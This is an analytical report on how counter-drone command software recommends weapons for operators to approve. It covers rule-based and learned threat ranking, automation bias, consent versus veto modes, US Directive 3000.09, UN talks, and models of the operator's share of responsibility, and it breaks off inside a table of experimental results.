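# Operator approval of weapons recommended by counter-drone command software

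## How counter-drone software recommends a weapon and what the operator approves

Counter-drone defence means finding small unmanned aircraft and stopping them before they reach a target such as a base, an airport, a power station or a column of vehicles. Defenders call any means of stopping a drone an effector. Soft kill means stopping the drone electronically, usually with a jammer that drowns out its radio or satellite-navigation signals. Hard kill means physically damaging it with a gun, a laser, a missile or an interceptor drone. Nets, which catch the drone whole, fall somewhere between. Effectors differ in range, cost and side effects, so a well-equipped force holds several. The current US inventory includes lasers, jammers and interceptors, according to a Task & Purpose (2026) report on a new Pentagon guide to it.

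Counter-drone command software connects sensors and effectors on one display and sends orders to the effectors. For each object in the air it keeps a track, a record of the object's position, speed, history and presumed identity. Many such programs also propose a particular effector for a particular track. This is an effector recommendation, and operator approval is a person's authorization to act on it. Formally, the person decides at this point, but how much remains to decide depends on what the software has already determined and how many seconds are left.

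### One drone, from detection to effect

Makers publish little about the logic inside these programs. Roux and van Vuuren (2007), reviewing ground-based air defence software in *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support*, noted that developers typically keep the inner workings secret. Two student teams at the US Navy's Naval Postgraduate School have published their designs. Arteche, Chivers and colleagues (2017) designed the structure of a command system for two submarine bases in *Drone Defense System Architecture for U.S. Navy Strategic Facilities*. Bullard, Ferrell and colleagues (2018) wrote decision rules for the steps from detecting a drone to choosing a weapon in *Counter Unmanned Aerial System Decision-Aid Logic Process (C-UAS DALP)*. Neither team built a working product, and both relied on published or assumed figures for sensors and weapons. Their reports show how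 software can arrive at a recommendation, but fielded systems may work differently.

When a radar detects an object, the software converts the return into a standard form (position, speed, size) and compares it with existing tracks. It adds the reading to the track that fits, or starts a new one if none does. Sensor fusion repeats this step for each sensor's readings, so that a radar return, a sound and a radio signal can all join the same track. Arteche and colleagues' design adds the readings one at a time because two sensors may not observe the drone at the same moment.

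In Bullard and colleagues' scheme, classification is gradual. The label starts as an unknown airborne object, becomes a possible drone once more sensor data supports it, and may end as a probable quadcopter. Military aircraft carry transponders that answer a coded "friend or foe" query, and a valid answer marks the track as friendly.

The software then ranks the remaining tracks by threat and pairs the most pressing one with an effector that is in range, loaded and working. It displays the recommendation to attack only once the track meets the rules of engagement, the standing orders on when forces may shoot. In this design, that mostly means crossing a boundary around the base. If the operator approves, the effector fires or transmits and the sensors scan again. The cycle repeats if the drone is still coming.

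Much has happened by then without the operator, as Bullard and colleagues intended. They aimed to make the human part "as simple as an authorization", with the operator checking only the rules of engagement and the danger to bystanders. They also proposed removing the operator from a later version because human decisions take too long.

### How the software ranks drones and chooses effectors

Roux and van Vuuren describe a threat as a combination of capability (what the aircraft could do) and intent (what its user means to do), of which only capability is fairly easy to assess. No sensor measures intent, so programs that rank threats use stand-ins such as heading, speed, altitude and pattern of movement. In Bullard and colleagues' very simple version, the faster and more directly an object approaches, the higher its threat, and among several inbound drones the one due to arrive first ranks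 highest.

Pairing can then follow fixed rules. Theirs, in slightly simplified wording, are these:

| Recommended effector | Speed and course | Distance | Extra condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | Closing faster than 100 mph (45 m/s), or course varying by more than 5 degrees | Half a mile (800 m) or more | None |
| Net | Closing slower than 100 mph, or course steady | Under half a mile | None |
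| Jammer | Closing slower than 100 mph, and course varying by more than 5 degrees | Under half a mile | Sensors have detected radio emissions |

Every rule requires that the target be approaching and not classified as friendly or neutral, that the effector be ready, and that a check find no danger to bystanders. A major advantage of such rules is that the operator can see which condition produced a recommendation, but working through them reveals gaps. They recommend no effector for a Phantom 4, a popular quadcopter with a top speed of about 45 mph, if it is flying straight in and is more than half a mile away. A slow, weaving drone that transmits at close range satisfies both the net rule and the jammer rule, and the table gives neither priority. Bullard and colleagues marked their thresholds as placeholders for users to adjust, but changing the numbers would not by itself settle which rule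 takes priority.

A second approach gives every drone a score. Palmas (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, prints one such formula, which serves as the conventional rival to a learned system. Leaving out a final rescaling, it is

w = (1/e) × [ d₁/(v₁r₁) + d₂/(v₂r₂) + d₃/(v₃r₃) ]

Here d is the distance from the drone to each of three protected zones, v is the zone's value, r is its radius in metres, and e is the drone's explosive power on a scale from 1 to 3. The formula adds 1,000 to the score of any drone already out of action, so a lower score must mean a higher priority.

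The formula misranks drones in a simple case. Palmas's zones have values of 2, 5 and 10 and radii of 10, 30 and 20 metres, respectively. If one drone is at the centre of the most valuable zone and another, with the same small charge, is at the centre of the least valuable, the first scores about 2.9 and the second about 0.9. The second, with the lower score, gets priority. This happens because the formula sums over all zones, and dividing by a small value and a small radius inflates the distance to the least valuable zone so much that this term outweighs the others. An operator who saw only the ranked list would have no way to notice the error, but one who also saw a map with the zones marked might.

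Both methods treat drones more or less one at a time. Mathematicians frame the whole task as the weapon-target assignment problem: choose which effector goes to which drone so as to maximise the total value of the drones stopped, or

Σᵢ vᵢ × [ 1 − Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ ]

where pᵢⱼ is the chance that one shot from effector j stops drone i, xᵢⱼ is the number of shots, and vᵢ is the importance of stopping that drone. The problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Software therefore often settles for approximations, and *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) goes as far as using a large language model for the assignment.

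Roux and van Vuuren distinguish threat-by-threat assignment, which gives the top-ranked threat the best weapon and moves down the list, from assignment that considers all threats together. In an invented example, a gun stops drone A 80 per cent of the time and drone B 60 per cent, while a jammer stops A 70 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent. If A is ranked as the greater threat, threat-by-threat assignment sends the gun to A and the jammer to B, and stops 0.9 drones on average. Considering both drones together reverses the assignment and stops 1.3. An operator who looks at A alone would see the software recommend the weaker weapon against the more dangerous drone, and might well wrongly reject it. Better optimisation can therefore make a single recommendation harder to judge by itself.

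Learned policies are even harder for an operator to inspect. Palmas used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Each drone that hit a zone reduced the reward by the drone's explosive power times the zone's value. The program trained for 80 million simulated steps on attacks by 50 drones against four guns or similar weapons. Over 500 simulated test attacks, it held average damage to 40.7 per cent of the possible maximum, against 52.1 per cent for the scoring formula. Part of that gain may reflect the formula's odd weighting, and the test attacks came from the same simulator as the training.

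Palmas presents the system as decision support, with a human who approves or changes its choices. No human took part in the tests, so the 40.7 per cent damage figure applies when every choice goes through unexamined. A drone flying at 20 m/s takes about five seconds to cross the 100 metres between its starting line and the ground that holds the targets, and with 50 drones, nobody could approve each choice individually. Palmas lists ways to clarify the program's reasoning as future work, so an operator would see a target for each weapon but no reason for the choice.

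*An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare*, a report on naval combat from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, reviews a tool that combines uncertain evidence into a ranking, which the sailor can weigh alongside his or her own. Having two rankings makes it easier to compare judgments than having a single recommendation with an approve button.

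### Where wrong recommendations come from

Even with sound logic, the software makes bad recommendations when its inputs are wrong, and the most important input is the presumed identity in the track. In the systems that Roux and van Vuuren reviewed, ranking begins with aircraft that another system has already classed as hostile, near hostile or unknown. An error in that classification carries into the ranking, which may still look as orderly as a correct one.

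Palmas's simulation shows how misleading a decent sensor can be. In the simulated swarm, 60 per cent of the drones carry a small charge, 30 per cent a medium one and 10 per cent a large one. The sensor labels 70 per cent of the large charges as large, but also 10 per cent of the small ones and 30 per cent of the medium ones. In a typical group of 100 drones, 22 are therefore labelled large, but only 7 of those carry a large charge. The scoring formula divides by explosive power, so each of the 6 small-charge drones labelled large has its score cut to a third, which moves it up the queue.

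Other weak inputs are assumptions written in beforehand. Bullard and colleagues' simulation classifies an object that flies straight as man-made and one that moves erratically as a bird, which the program then drops. This test misclassifies birds that fly steadily and drones that weave. The simulation's check for danger to bystanders relies mainly on settings about land use around the base, so it cannot detect a crowd that gathered there this afternoon; the report leaves that to the operator. Small drones also fly low among buildings and clutter, where sensors struggle to track them continuously, as Schmidt and Welsch (2021) point out in *Command and Control*, a chapter from a NATO-linked air power institute. Gaps in a track lead to poor estimates of speed and course, and nearly everything above depends on those estimates.

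### Three judgments in one approval

When the operator presses the button, the press answers three separate questions.

The first is whether the object is hostile. A friendly unit's small quadcopter might fly home to its base without a transponder. Under Bullard and colleagues' rules, the software would recommend attacking it because it gives no friendly reply, its sound and size match a small drone, and it crosses the boundary. The rules treat a missing reply as grounds for shooting. Schmidt and Welsch describe something similar in military practice, where force normally requires a hostile act or hostile intent, but in the most extreme case "the absence of friendly behaviour" may suffice. They expect intent to be hard to establish where many friendly and neutral drones are flying. Preventing the attack on the quadcopter would take information from outside the program, such as a flight schedule,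 a radio call or a look through the camera.

The operator then decides whether to engage the drone now. Suppose a hobbyist's camera drone crosses the corner of the protected zone on a course that will take it out again in a few seconds. The software correctly identifies it as a drone, as not friendly, and as inside the zone. Its recommendation to engage is still a poor one if the wreck would land on a car park and the drone could be left to fly away. A few more seconds of tracking would show whether the drone is turning away, but waiting also leaves less time to act, and the operator has to weigh the two.

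The operator also has to judge the choice of effector. A jammer that attacks the radio link has no effect on a drone without one, whether the drone follows a stored route or takes its commands through a fibre-optic cable. A jammer aimed at satellite navigation could still disturb a stored route. Bullard and colleagues' jammer rule requires detected radio emissions, but this is only a partial safeguard, because the emissions may come from another transmitter close by or from a video sender on a drone that needs no commands from the ground. Even an operator who is right about the first two questions may fail to stop the drone, because by the time the jammer has visibly failed there may be no time to try anything else.

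A drone hit by gunfire or cut off from its controller can fall or fly out of control, so Bullard and colleagues favour nets where the ground below is crowded, although nets have a short range and must be reloaded by hand after each shot. Jamming can cut radio links that friendly forces and civilians use, so Schmidt and Welsch want it coordinated with the other users of the spectrum. Interceptors are limited in number, and *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (2026) gives a formula for how many are wasted on threats that an earlier interceptor in the same salvo had already stopped. Hong (2026) proves in *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats* that when identical interceptors are launched together against identical threats, the best strategy is to spread them as evenly as possible. With six interceptors, three drones and a 70 per cent chance of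 stopping a drone with each shot, sending two interceptors at each drone lets 0.27 drones through on average, while splitting them three, two and one lets 0.42 through.

A log of button presses doesn't show which of the three questions the operator considered. A rejection is just as ambiguous, because it might mean that the drone is friendly, that it is too early to engage, or that the weapon is wrong. The reason matters because an operator who doubts only the jammer needs a quick way to pick the gun, and one who doubts the drone's identity needs the camera.

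### How many seconds remain

Decision time is what remains after detection, classification and the effector's delay. For example, if sensors first track a drone at 3,000 metres and the defender must stop it by 500 metres, a drone flying at 50 m/s covers that distance in 50 seconds. If classification takes 15 seconds and the effector needs 10 to aim and act, the operator has 25 seconds for all three questions. If five such drones arrive together and one operator handles them in turn, the operator has 5 seconds for each.

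Even that assumes that the five drones are classified in parallel and that there is an effector for each. A single effector that needs 10 seconds per drone would take up the whole 50 seconds. Detection distance matters more than any change to the display. If the first track had appeared at 1,750 metres, the drone would have reached the 500-metre line in only 25 seconds, leaving the operator no time. The operator has more time against an ordinary quadcopter. Bullard and colleagues cite a 2016 test in which a portable radar detected a Phantom at about 1,700 metres. At 20 m/s, with the same delays, that leaves 35 seconds.

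Arteche and colleagues ran the same kind of calculation as a simulation. Their drone started one mile away and flew at about 43 m/s. The defence always stopped it when total reaction time was 20 seconds and never did when it was 27. The change is this sharp mostly because the drone arrives in about 38 seconds and the model reserves 12 of those for detection, processing and the effector, leaving roughly 26 for reaction. They concluded that a human operator was viable if sensors could detect drones beyond 4,000 feet (about 1,200 metres).

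The simulation treats reaction time purely as a delay. Its single target is always a real threat, so there is never a wrong recommendation to catch, and time spent thinking can only make the result worse. The simulation can therefore show when there is no time left for an operator, but it can't measure the benefit of having one.

### Consent, veto and the ways approval goes wrong

In consent mode, the system acts only if the operator approves, while in veto mode it acts unless the operator stops it in time. Arteche and colleagues anticipated this choice when they listed three possible designs for their decision module: a human who decides, a program that decides, and a program that decides but lets a human intervene. If the operator in the five-drone example gets through only three, the other two fly on unopposed in consent mode. In veto mode, the software engages both without anyone having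 looked at them.

Schmidt and Welsch add that more urgent decisions require the authority to engage to be held at a lower level, closer to the person at the weapon. A single operator may therefore have to make the whole judgment within seconds, with no senior officer to consult.

Psychologists call it automation bias when people rely on an automated aid more than its accuracy and the other available evidence warrant. It leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, as when the operator approves the attack on the friendly quadcopter although the camera picture shows whose it is. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no alert. An operator who watches only the alerts could make this second error with Bullard and colleagues' simulated program, which dismisses a weaving object as a bird.

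The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting automated advice that is correct or at least better than one's own judgment. An example is an operator who refuses the joint solution for drones A and B because it seems obvious that the gun should be used on A. Either fault can kill people in air defence, and training operators to distrust the software could reduce overreliance but cause algorithm aversion.

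Rubber-stamping means approving recommendations without checking them, so operators approve wrong ones about as often as right ones. A high approval rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping, because nearly all the recommendations may have been right. The better evidence is how often operators approve wrong recommendations, such as using a weapon on a quadcopter that is already flying home or a hobbyist's drone at the corner of the zone, or jamming a drone that isn't using a radio link.

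## What rules and makers' documents say about the approval step

The approval steps described so far come from student designs. Public evidence about the software that armed forces are buying comes mostly from press releases, product pages and government rules. These documents can establish that an approval step exists and what a designer must show the operator, but not whether the operator reads it.

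### Lattice

Anduril Industries, an American defence company, makes Lattice, software that links sensors and weapons from different manufacturers. In November 2025 the US Army chose it as the fire-control software for its Integrated Battle Command System Maneuver programme (IBCS-M), which covers counter-drone defence for moving units and bases. In March 2026 Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (JIATF-401), which coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work, also chose Lattice and placed an $87 million order, the first under a contract that the U.S. Army (2026) valued at up to $20 billion over ten years.

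In its release on the IBCS-M decision, which ASDNews reprinted as *Anduril Selected for US Army's Integrated Battle Command System Maneuver Program*, Anduril writes that the system lets one operator manage several threats at once, "automates fire control" and shortens the time from detection to defeat. The company does not mention an operator approving or rejecting an engagement, or the software proposing one.

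Fire control usually means the calculations that aim a weapon and time its shot. A system could automate these in either consent mode or veto mode, so the term doesn't show which one Lattice uses. Anduril is equally vague about a live-fire trial in Arizona, crediting Lattice with four kills in four attempts without saying what the operator did.

Anduril is clearer about speed. It warns that drone swarms can strike "before human decision loops close" and that current systems can't carry out the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to destroying it, fast enough. Human decision appears here only as a delay, much as in Arteche and colleagues' simulation. In its text on the JIATF-401 order, published in COTS Journal as *IATF-401 Selects Lattice as Enterprise Tactical Command and Control Platform for C-UAS*, Anduril promises detection, tracking, classification and engagement "in seconds".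 If that covers the whole sequence, any approval has to happen within those seconds. If approval takes additional time, a buyer can learn little from the promise about how long an engagement takes.

According to the trade publication Army Technology, Lattice filters incoming data so that users see only what is relevant, and users then respond by instructing other systems. This sounds closer to consent mode, because a person issues the order. However, the passage describes Lattice in general, including its use in port surveillance, and not the settings that an air defence unit would choose. An approval step also cannot catch a hostile drone that the filtering has wrongly left off the screen.

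JIATF-401's own account, *Joint Interagency Task Force spearheads contract, unifies drone defenses* (Scher, 2026), is no more specific. Scher quotes the task force's director as saying that testing had made the need for a common command system clear, but doesn't report whether those tests covered operators' decisions.

These documents don't show whether units run Lattice in consent mode, in veto mode or in both. Lattice may have an approval step even if they don't describe one. A company writing for buyers may think an approve button too ordinary to mention, and armed forces have good reasons to keep their engagement settings private.

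### Two other products

The Australian manufacturer DroneShield describes the operator's part more fully on its product page, *DroneSentry-C2*. According to the page, the software combines radio, radar and camera data and shows a threat level that grows as evidence accumulates. One version runs on a tablet and lets the operator activate "drone defeat systems" where the law allows. Another provides live camera feeds so that someone at a distance can check what the sensors have found.

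In DroneShield's description, a person chooses the effector and triggers it. The company doesn't describe the software recommending one, so there may be no recommendation for the operator to approve without scrutiny. Automation bias could still affect the earlier judgment of whether the drone is hostile, because the operator might accept a wrong threat level from the software.

Denmark's 2026 contract with the Danish company Systematic seems to keep AI even further from the weapon. According to the Danish site Krigeren, the new system will analyse and combine data, pick out patterns, anomalies and possible threats, and give the armed forces a shared picture for making decisions, which civilian authorities such as the police can also receive. Krigeren describes the system as supporting everything up to the point where someone decides on a response and carries it out, and does not mention effector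 recommendations.

The makers say much more about detection than about the moment of engagement, even though the operator's legal responsibility lies in the engagement. The three sets of descriptions are promotional or second-hand, and they do not establish that Lattice automates more than its rivals, since the companies may be advertising different things.

### Human judgment in Directive 3000.09

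The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is the main American policy on how much a weapon may do by itself. Its central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force.

Analysts at the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, explain that this requirement means a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, "which can then operate autonomously". It does not demand an approve button. On this reading, a commander who checks that no friendly aircraft are due and then switches a gun to automatic fire for the next hour may well have exercised the required judgment, even though nobody approves the individual shots.

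However, the approval step affects how the directive classifies a weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although software may find, track and rank them first. Counter-drone software in consent mode normally fits this description. Veto mode corresponds to an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which selects targets itself while an operator can stop it.

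Autonomous weapons generally need the agreement of several senior officials before development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed base against time-critical or saturation attacks, as long as they select objects, not people, as targets. Defending a base against a drone swarm fits the second exemption well. A maker could therefore offer both semi-autonomous and operator-supervised modes for base defence without the senior review, although the ordinary legal and safety reviews would still apply.

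A weapon outside the exemption counts as semi-autonomous because an operator selects the target, and the definition doesn't require the operator to think about the choice. An operator who approves every recommendation within a second keeps the weapon in the same category as one who checks the camera each time.

Command software fits awkwardly into these categories because it connects sensors and weapons that may each have been reviewed separately. *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole software-linked kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. Reviewers would then presumably have to examine the operator's console as well as the gun.

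The directive requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, that give transparent feedback on the system's status, and that provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements concern the state of the machine more than the quality of its advice. A screen that showed a track, a recommended jammer and a light confirming that the jammer was ready could arguably meet them. It would not have to show the camera picture, the reason for choosing a jammer or the next-best effector, which an operator would need to judge identity, timing and choice of weapon.

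*DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), a summary written for the department, says the directive also requires people who authorize or operate such weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. This duty is the same whether an operator has five seconds per drone or a minute.

This text may soon change. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version had appeared by the end of that month, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* ("Death by a thousand cuts"), a Russian-language summary of a Washington Post report. The law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days, according to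 the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

The memorandum gives some hint of what the update might favour. It calls for AI that is controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". Supervision in veto mode would meet that definition as easily as approval of each shot. Before any revised text existed, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what safeguards would accompany any revision that shortened testing or curtailed operators' ability to exercise judgment.

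### Rules that mention automation bias

The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a set of voluntary commitments that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. It says states should train personnel who "use or approve the use of" military AI to understand what the systems can and cannot do, so that they can make judgments suited to the context and "mitigate the risk of automation bias" (quoted in Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026).

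This provision covers the counter-drone operator, and it sensibly calls for knowledge of limitations as well as capabilities. But a state could comply by running a course, without finding out whether operators rejected more wrong recommendations afterwards. The provision may also conflict with how companies sell the software. DroneShield advertises its tablet version as needing "minimal operator training", which is an advantage for a unit short of specialists. There is a conflict if the training saved is practice in recognizing when the software has misclassified a bird or a friendly drone, but not if it is only practice with the buttons.

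The second text is a draft by government experts working under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. According to Kahn and colleagues, the May 2025 version included a directive to "implement measures to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Detecting the bias would mean checking how operators handled wrong recommendations, which goes further than the Political Declaration. But the clause includes no method for doing this, and the word "or" would let a state try to mitigate the bias without detecting it.

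It is unclear what happened to the automation-bias clause. The experts met in Geneva until 4 September 2026, and the Washington Post's sources say that American and Russian diplomats cut several provisions in about 15 hours on the last day. According to RTVI's account of the Post's report, the cuts included requirements that systems work predictably and reliably, and a provision that a person must check AI-selected targets before a strike. RTVI doesn't mention the automation-bias clause. The State Department, the Russian foreign ministry and the UN did not answer the Post's questions.

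The experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on its legal nature, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The convention's review conference took up the matter in November. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, while arms producers including the United States, Israel and Russia objected. The convention works by consensus, so the objections were enough to block them. Delegates gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* attributes the choice of the word "develop" to some delegations' refusal to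 accept "negotiate".

Even a binding version of the rules might do little for the approval step in counter-drone software. The talks concern lethal autonomous weapons, which A News describes as able to select and engage targets without human intervention. Software in consent mode falls outside that description because a person intervenes every time, so the rules on automation bias might not cover the operators most exposed to it unless the drafters extend them to systems that only recommend.

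### Whether anyone must count wrong approvals

Neither Directive 3000.09 nor the provisions on automation bias require measuring how often operators approve wrong recommendations. The directive requires realistic testing, and testers could choose to include wrong recommendations and record how operators respond. But if the recommendations in the test happened to be right, a system could pass with operators who approved everything.

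Measuring the rate in service would require a log of what the software recommended, what the operator did and what the object turned out to be. The logs that DroneShield advertises contain the drone's manufacturer, location, duration and radio identifier, which are useful for studying drones but wouldn't be enough to study operators' decisions.

The Pentagon may also not keep such records unless it is firmly required to. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials responsible for 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials for three of the projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor them after deployment, although the department's guidelines encourage it, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials for four said their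 project's requirements weren't aligned with those guidelines. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and KJZZ doesn't identify any of them as counter-drone software, but the survey suggests that written principles don't always describe what happens in practice.

The Pentagon's newest counter-drone orders require records of decisions on whether a unit may obtain and use the equipment, rather than of an operator's approval of a recommended weapon. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that officials must log any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". According to the department's release on the original September memo, reprinted as The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the policy leaves the rules for operational use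 unchanged. It also bars the services from repeating a weapons safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk". Makers update this software often (DroneShield does so quarterly), and a new approval screen could change how readily operators accept a wrong recommendation. Whether that would trigger a new review depends on whether reviewers count operators' mistakes among the weapon's risks.

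## What mathematical models predict about operators and recommendations

Mathematical models can estimate, under stated conditions, how many wrong approvals to expect from an operator who does the job well. Anyone counting operators' wrong approvals would need this estimate to interpret the count. None of the models discussed here uses data from counter-drone consoles, although one uses the example of a weapon that classifies targets and leaves an operator to authorize or stop each engagement.

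### Why a sensible operator agrees more readily after an alert

Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s, applies to any observer sorting ambiguous objects into two kinds, such as hostile drones and harmless objects. It reduces the evidence about each object to one score. Hostile drones tend to score higher, but the two sets of scores overlap, so some harmless objects look more threatening than some hostile ones.

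The observer's sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average scores of hostile and harmless objects, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread). The response threshold is the score above which the observer treats an object as hostile. An observer who sets the threshold halfway between the averages classifies 69 per cent of each kind correctly with a d′ of 1, and 87 per cent with a d′ of 2.3. An observer who lowers the threshold catches more hostile drones but also mistakes more harmless objects for hostile ones, while sensitivity stays the same.

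The best threshold depends on how common hostile drones are and what each mistake costs. The observer should attack when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a hostile drone as from a harmless object, where

β = (1 − P)/P × F/M

P is the proportion of objects that are hostile, F is the penalty for attacking a harmless object, and M is the penalty for leaving a hostile one alone.

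A recommendation changes P, the probability that a track is hostile. If the software is better than chance, a track it labels a target is more likely to be hostile than a track chosen at random. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) gives an abstract example that carries over easily to drones. Half the objects are hostile, a miss is twice as bad as a false attack, and the operator and the software each distinguish hostile from harmless objects with a d′ of 1. Without software, the operator should attack even if the evidence favours "harmless" by up to 2 to 1. After an alert, the operator should attack even if their own evidence favours "harmless" by up to 3.7 to 1. If the software gives no alert, the operator should attack only if their own evidence favours "hostile" by at least 1.4 to 1.

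An operator can be right to approve an attack on weaker evidence when the software recommends it than when it does not. Automation bias begins when the operator lowers the evidence threshold further than the software's accuracy warrants. Meyer and Kuchar note that the correct gap between the thresholds with and without a recommendation depends only on the software's accuracy, not on the operator's ability or the costs.

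### How much a second opinion adds

Using two thresholds makes the operator and the software together more accurate than either alone, but often only slightly. When both have a d′ of 1, Meyer and Kuchar calculate that the best possible combination has a d′ of about 1.3. When the software has a d′ of 2 and the operator has a d′ of 1, their combined d′ is only about 2.06. If hostile and harmless objects are equally common and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the proportion of correct decisions rises from 84.1 per cent for the software alone to 84.8 per cent for the combination.

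Some of the possible gain is lost because the software passes on only a yes or a no. If it passed on its full evidence and the operator combined this perfectly with their own, d′ would reach 2.24 and about 86.8 per cent of decisions would be correct. This is a reason to show the operator a graded score, as long as the operator can interpret it.

These figures are upper limits. An operator whose judgment is much worse than the software's does worse than the software alone if he or she trusts it too little, and an operator with better judgment than the software can do worse than he or she would alone by trusting it too much. An approval step can therefore reduce accuracy if the operator's trust is badly calibrated, a possibility the rules on human judgment do not cover.

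### The operator's share of the outcome

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) presents a model for measuring how much of what happens depends on the operator. In the model, information passes through four steps. The software and the operator each gather readings on an object, estimate what it is and choose an action. The software's conclusion may affect the operator's estimate. The system then carries out an action that depends on one or both choices.

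For the weapon example, they reduce this to two variables. Y is the software's classification of an object (target or not), and X is the operator's choice to attack or not, which settles the outcome. They measure uncertainty with entropy, written H and counted in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a foregone conclusion has none. The operator's share is

H(X|Y) / H(X)

The denominator is the uncertainty, over many objects, about whether the operator will attack. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains once the software's classification is known. The share is zero if the operator always follows the software and 100 per cent if the operator's choices are unrelated to the software's classifications.

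Suppose the software labels half of all tracks as targets and the operator follows nine in ten labels of either kind. Before the label is known, an attack is as likely as not, so H(X) is 1 bit. Once the label is known, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. The operator's share is therefore 47 per cent, although the operator and the software disagree only 10 per cent of the time.

The share measures the operator's influence, good or bad. An operator who tossed a coin for every track would have a share of 100 per cent. Douer and Meyer argue only that meaningful human control requires some causal influence, so a share near zero is a warning that such control may be missing, but a high share does not show that the operator's judgment is good.

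The formula also gives no useful result when a log contains only approvals and rejections of recommendations to attack, because Y never varies. It gives a share of 100 per cent to anyone who rejects even one recommendation, and zero divided by zero to anyone who approves them all. To use the measure on counter-drone software, an analyst would also need records of the tracks that the software did not recommend attacking.

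In this model, the operator has the same share of responsibility in consent mode and veto mode, because the operator sees the same information and has the last word in both. The only difference is that the operator must act to attack in consent mode and to stop an attack in veto mode. Douer and Meyer say this equivalence holds for some designs when time is ignored.

### What happens when the software is much better

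The main prediction is that the operator's share falls as the software becomes more sensitive relative to the operator. Douer and Meyer calculate the share for a rational operator when one object in five is a real target and the same costs apply to the software and the operator. The share is below 20 per cent once the software is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and close to zero once it is more than three times as sensitive. When the two are equally sensitive, the share is 40 to 60 per cent if both are accurate and 60 to 80 per cent if both are poor, because a rational operator gives weak advice less weight.

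The operator's share is larger when the software's designers and the operator value mistakes differently. Suppose the software is three times as sensitive as the operator, but its makers have set it to flag almost anything, while the operator cares most about sparing friendly aircraft. When their thresholds differ by more than a factor of ten, the operator's share rises from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent. So a wary operator may be right to overrule software that is better at telling drones apart.

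An operator with a small average share of responsibility can still be useful in particular cases. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, point out that the average can be calculated only over many decisions made under stable conditions, not for a single event. They offer separate measures for single events, including one that compares the final estimate with what each source alone would have implied.

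In one numerical example, the software has a d′ (a measure of how well it tells signals from noise) of 2, and the human has a d′ of 1.5. When the software flags an object, the probability that it is a real signal is 72 per cent. The human's own observation, however, is about 30 times as likely if the object is noise as if it is a signal. Combining the two lowers the probability of a signal to 8 per cent, and the human supplies 79 per cent of the information behind that estimate. Rejecting the alert is reasonable, but it will be wrong 8 per cent of the time, and an investigator who looked only at the outcome of one of those cases would blame a person who had judged well.

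### Predicted, measured and felt shares

Real people may not combine evidence as the formulas require. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two laboratory experiments with students at Tel Aviv University. In a mock factory inspection, participants saw a rectangle on a screen and decided whether it came from a set of mostly short rectangles (intact items) or mostly long ones (defective items). A red or green square showed how an automatic system had classified the item. Participants gained one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

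The researchers controlled the participants' sensitivity by changing how much the two sets overlapped. Each participant used two systems for 100 rounds each. In the first experiment, with 60 students, the systems differed in sensitivity. In the second, with 30, both systems were equally sensitive, but one had a much lower threshold and flagged about 80 per cent of all items. The measured share comes from applying the entropy formula to the participants' actual choices.

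| Experiment | Participant's d′ | System's d′ | System's threshold | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Same as participant's | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.3 | Same as participant's | 12% | 46% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 1 | Same as participant's | 87% | 85% |
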